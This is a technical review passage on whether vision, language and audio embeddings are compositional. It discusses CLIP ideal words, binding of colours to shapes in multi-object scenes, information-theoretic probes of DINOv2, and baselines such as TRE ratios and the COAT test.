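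The phrase "green house" can also suggest a greenhouse, and this extra meaning shifts the ideal word for green. The shift is smaller when the set has more objects. If the vectors for all the other phrases are exactly additive, then with three colours and two objects (bikes and houses), a third of the extra meaning goes into the ideal word for green. This moves the rebuilt vector for "green bike" slightly towards "greenhouse". With five colours and four objects, only a fifth of the extra meaning goes into the ideal word.

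Trager and colleagues used a set of the larger size to make pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works from caption vectors. With the vector for the original caption, "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected the meaning of "green" in the pictures. When they used the vector rebuilt from ideal words instead, "green" meant only the colour. The rebuilt vector is more literal here, and the reconstruction error is the phrase's second meaning.

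Averaging can also remove an unwanted part. In a dataset of land birds and water birds, CLIP tends to classify the bird by its background. Trager and colleagues averaged the caption vectors for each kind of bird over both backgrounds. This raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45% to 65%, and overall accuracy from 84% to 88%.

The averages can come from pictures instead of captions. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, averaged CLIP's vectors to get one average for all pictures of red objects, another for all pictures of spheres, and so on. They trained a linear model to recognise combinations such as red spheres from a picture's similarity to these averages. The score is 1 if the model ranks every picture of the combination above all the others.

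| Source of the part vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds by colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled pictures | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Principal component analysis, no labels | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| The researchers' own method, no labels | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Random vectors | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Methods that find parts without labels do well on the simple shapes but not on the birds. The comparison favours the labelled averages, though, because the same labels define the combinations in the test. The unlabelled parts may combine well into groups of birds that the labels don't describe.

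### Scenes with two objects

All of these pictures have one main object. In a scene with several objects, a model also has to record which attribute belongs to which object, which researchers call binding. A sum of colours and shapes leaves this out, so it is the same for "red cube and blue sphere" as for "blue cube and red sphere".

If the parts are whole objects, the two scenes have different parts, and their sums will generally differ. However, this requires a longer list of parts, and an object missing from the data has no vector.

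We can write each object's vector as a colour vector, a shape vector and an interaction. When we subtract one scene from the other, the colour and shape vectors cancel, and only the interactions remain:

difference = i(red cube) + i(blue sphere) − i(blue cube) − i(red sphere)

A sum of colours and shapes could therefore explain 95% of the variance in a set of scenes and still not distinguish these two, while the remaining 5% could be enough to tell them apart perfectly.

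Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested CLIP and several composition functions on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. For each function, they trained the word vectors so that the combined vector for a label would match CLIP's vector for the picture. Besides addition, they tried four functions:

- multiplication of the word vectors, coordinate by coordinate
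- circular convolution, which mixes every coordinate of one vector with every coordinate of the other and returns a vector of the same length
- a type-logical model, in which a noun is a vector and an adjective is a matrix that transforms it
- a role-filler model, which convolves each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as adjective or noun, and adds up the results

Each picture came with one right label and four wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy on combinations absent from training.

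| Model | One object ("red cube") | Two objects ("red cube") | Relation ("cube behind sphere") |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92 | 31 | 0 |
| CLIP, trained further on these pictures | 79 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Addition | 85 | 21 | 25 |
| Multiplication | 5 | 0.1 | 26 |
| Circular convolution | 4 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Type-logical | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Role-filler | 81 | 20 | 23 |

With one object, addition and the role-filler model both do well. The two models are nearly the same in this case, because a colour word that is always an adjective just gets a different vector.

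In the two-object test, the label still names only one object, but two of the wrong labels swap the attributes, such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube" for a picture of a red cube beside a yellow sphere. Adding word vectors can't solve this test, whatever the vectors are. Leaving aside differences in vector length, the picture's similarities to "red cube" and "yellow sphere" have the same total as its similarities to "red sphere" and "yellow cube", so the two right labels can't both score higher than both wrong ones.

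Unchanged CLIP could reach its above-chance score of 31% just by recognising the colours and shapes, which is enough to rule out two of the wrong labels. Guessing among the remaining three would get 33%. CLIP's mistakes fit this explanation, as 98% of them had either the colour or the shape right.

The scores near zero have a different cause. The type-logical model got 99% on the training combinations, and multiplication got 87%. When the right label was a new combination, most of the swapped labels were familiar combinations, and the models seem to have ranked those higher. So a composition function can be flexible enough to represent binding yet learn nothing that carries over to new objects.

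In the relational test, addition, multiplication and convolution all ignore word order. They can recognise the two shapes, but they get the relation right only half the time and then have to guess which shape comes first, which gives 25% accuracy. Unchanged CLIP got 27% on the training arrangements and 0% on the new ones, which were all cylinders in front of cubes. The 0% may therefore reflect a few captions more than relations in general.

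### Binding within pictures and within captions

CLIP could fail these tests because its vectors don't record the pairing, or because its two networks record it in different ways. To distinguish these explanations, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) studied the picture vectors and the caption vectors separately in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. For each kind of object, they trained a linear classifier to predict the object's colour or other attribute from the vector of a two-object scene, and tested it on new scenes.

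| Accuracy | Coloured shapes | Animals with various attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a picture to its caption or the swapped one | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Reading an object's attribute from the picture vector | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reading an object's attribute from the caption vector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching after a linear transformation of the caption vectors | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Guessing among eight attributes would score 0.12, but that baseline is too easy, because a classifier given the two colours in the scene, but not which object had which, would score about 0.5. As a stricter control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. The same kind of classifier scored 0.66 on these encoders' picture vectors and 0.85 on their caption vectors. It scores clearly higher on CLIP's vectors, especially for pictures.

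The representations still encode which colour goes with which shape in more crowded scenes, though less well. As the number of objects grew, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for captions but fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for pictures. In another test, a classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. This test depends on the pairing, because a list of the colours and shapes alone would be the same with or without the red sphere.

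For the last row of the table, the researchers left CLIP unchanged and multiplied every caption vector by one matrix, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. No matrix could have restored the pairing if it had been missing from either set of vectors. The gain was smaller with real photographs, where accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.74 on a benchmark that swaps words in the captions.

These results do not contradict those of Lewis and colleagues, who tested binding and generalisation to new objects together. Koishigarina and colleagues tested only binding.

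### Objects or concepts as parts

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, rebuilt representations of the same two-object scenes once from vectors for whole objects and once from vectors for separate concepts, such as colours and shapes. Each part's vector was the average over all scenes containing that part. The table gives the share of variance explained when each part has one vector for the first position in the scene and another for the second.

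| Vectors | From objects | From concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, pictures | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Untrained network, captions | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Untrained network, pictures | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The concepts already explain much of the variance in the untrained networks' vectors, so the baseline for CLIP's figures is the untrained networks' figures, not zero. Position matters a great deal for pictures. Giving each concept the same vector in both positions lowers the share of variance that the concepts explain in CLIP's picture vectors from 0.71 to 0.30.

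Objects add only about 10 percentage points to what the concepts explain, but those points hold the information about binding. Subtracting the concept vectors from CLIP's caption vectors reduced a classifier's accuracy in recognising concepts from 1.00 to 0.06, but its accuracy in recognising objects fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. For pictures, accuracy in recognising objects fell from 0.96 to 0.85. Subtracting the object vectors left the classifier unable to recognise either concepts or objects.

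Uselis and colleagues then tested whether a simple rule produces the object vectors from the concepts. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from the names of the concepts, and tested the networks on scenes made of held-out objects. Once the training data covered more than 30% of the objects, classifiers recognised the right concepts in the predicted vectors over 80% of the time. They recognised the right objects much less often, and never more than 20% of the time for pictures. CLIP's object vectors thus behave more like entries in a lookup table than like the output of a rule, at least for rules that such networks can find.

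The researchers then trained their own pairs of encoders on artificial scenes described by symbols. With enough variety in the training data, these models recognised objects they had never seen. When there were 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training rose from 30% to 40%.

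Addition still failed to reproduce the binding in these successful models, but a slightly richer rule worked:

scene ≈ sum of the concept vectors + v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × v₄

Here each of the four concepts in the scene has a second vector v, which depends on the object's position, and × multiplies matching coordinates. Across about 500 models, those that generalised better fitted this rule better. When applied to CLIP, the rule recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects. An additive score would be imperfect for both kinds of model, even though one kind follows a simple rule and the other apparently does not.

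### Binding measured in bits

A classifier's accuracy depends on the number of objects and attributes, which makes it hard to compare results across different kinds of scenes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much a representation reduces uncertainty about which objects are present, in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Suppose we know that a scene contains two objects, and that its colors are red and blue and its shapes are a cube and a sphere. Only two pairings are possible, so the binding, meaning which color goes with which shape, carries one bit of information.

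Each of their pictures contained 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. On the test pictures, specifying which objects were present took 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 specified the colours and shapes and 32.9 specified which colours went with which shapes. The researchers trained probes to predict the objects from the vectors of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without captions. Subtracting the probes' remaining uncertainty from 39.9 bits gives an estimate of the information in the vectors, though a better probe could find more.

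DINOv2 produces one vector for each small patch of the picture and one that summarises the whole.

| Vectors and probe | Bits recovered | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 5.7 | 14% |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 17.9 | 45% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 19.4 | 49% |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 36.8 | 92% |

Most of the binding is therefore available in the patches but missing from the summary. Almost all the information the linear probe recovered was about which colours and shapes were present, and only 0.3 bits were about binding. The quadratic probe, which can also use products of two coordinates, recovered 12.5 bits of binding. Koishigarina and colleagues did well with linear classifiers, but they used a different model and, in their main test, only two objects.

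Huang and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with CLIP, using the summary vector together with the average of the patches. On pictures with seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP retained 48% of the binding information, DINOv2 retained 42%, and a version of CLIP that takes larger pictures retained 56%. DINOv2 scored slightly higher on photographs labelled with common attributes.

These amounts cover only the features and objects the researchers listed, so this measure also depends on parts the researchers chose. A probe can also extract information that the model itself may never use, as when CLIP fails to match captions to images.

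### Choosing a baseline

A score for pictures can look good for reasons that have nothing to do with the chosen parts. Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, noticed that some networks produce vectors that are easy to rebuild from almost anything. They therefore divided the tree reconstruction error (TRE) for the real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones:

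TRE ratio = TRE with real attributes / TRE with random attributes

A ratio well below 1 shows that the error is not low just because the vectors are close together or easy to fit. Guo and colleagues shuffled the labels in their study of sentences, which serves the same purpose. Shuffling also preserves how often each attribute occurs, which random assignment may not do.

Sylvain and colleagues compared the ratio with how accurately networks classified pictures of kinds they had never seen, given only a list of each kind's attributes. Accuracy tended to be higher when the ratio was lower, with correlations of −0.90 for birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes. They suggest the link is weakest for scenes because scene attributes are averages over many pictures and may not apply to a particular one. A low ratio does not show that a network represents each attribute separately, because birds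 of one species share most of their attributes, and a network that only grouped birds by species would probably also beat random labels.

The Compositional Object Algebra Test, which Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, developed for scenes with several objects, needs no fitted part vectors. It takes two scenes, A and C, and adds the same objects in the same places to produce B and D. If the representation z is additive, adding the objects changes both scenes' vectors in the same way, so z_B − z_A + z_C should equal z_D. The score is

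COAT = 1 − L(D) / average L(random picture)

where L(D) is the distance between z_B − z_A + z_C and z_D, and L(random picture) is the distance to some other picture's vector instead. Dividing by this average rules out a high score from vectors that all lie close together.

A network could also pass by ignoring most of the scene, for example by recording that two objects were added but not their colour. Xie and colleagues therefore compared D with versions of it that had one object or attribute changed. A network gets a score only if z_B − z_A + z_C is closer to D than to the altered scenes significantly more than half the time.

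The last baseline uses raw pixels. If objects don't overlap, adding one changes the same pixels in the same way regardless of which other objects are present, so raw pixels are almost perfectly additive. They scored 97% on such scenes and 75% when objects partly hid one another. A network has to score higher than raw pixels before we can credit it with additive structure that was not already in the image.

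Slot attention, a network designed to give each object its own section of the vector, scored 49% on the scenes with overlap. Removing duplicate sections raised its score to 61%. The score reached 77%, just above the score for the pixels, only after the researchers used the part of the network that redraws the picture to find and remove unused sections. IODINE, another network of this kind, scored 48%, and ordinary autoencoders failed the test with altered scenes.

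The same baseline is even harder to beat with sound, because sound waves add up when several sources play at once. *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations* (Chen, Steers and colleagues, 2026) adapted both COAT and TRE to artificial recordings with up to four sources, each with its own timbre, pitch, loudness and repetition rate. In both versions, 1 is the best score.

| Representation | COAT-style score | TRE-style score |
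|---|---|---|
| Sound wave at a lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Seven trained networks | 0.26 to 0.41 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Random vectors | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The sound wave scores far better by comparison when the parts are whole sources and far worse when they are attributes such as pitch, because a wave has no separate component for each pitch. The random vectors are a weak control for the TRE-style score, which is a cosine similarity with no correction for vectors that point in similar directions. Chen and colleagues did not report a test with shuffled attributes, so we can't tell how much of the 0.87 to 0.99 score depends on the real attributes.
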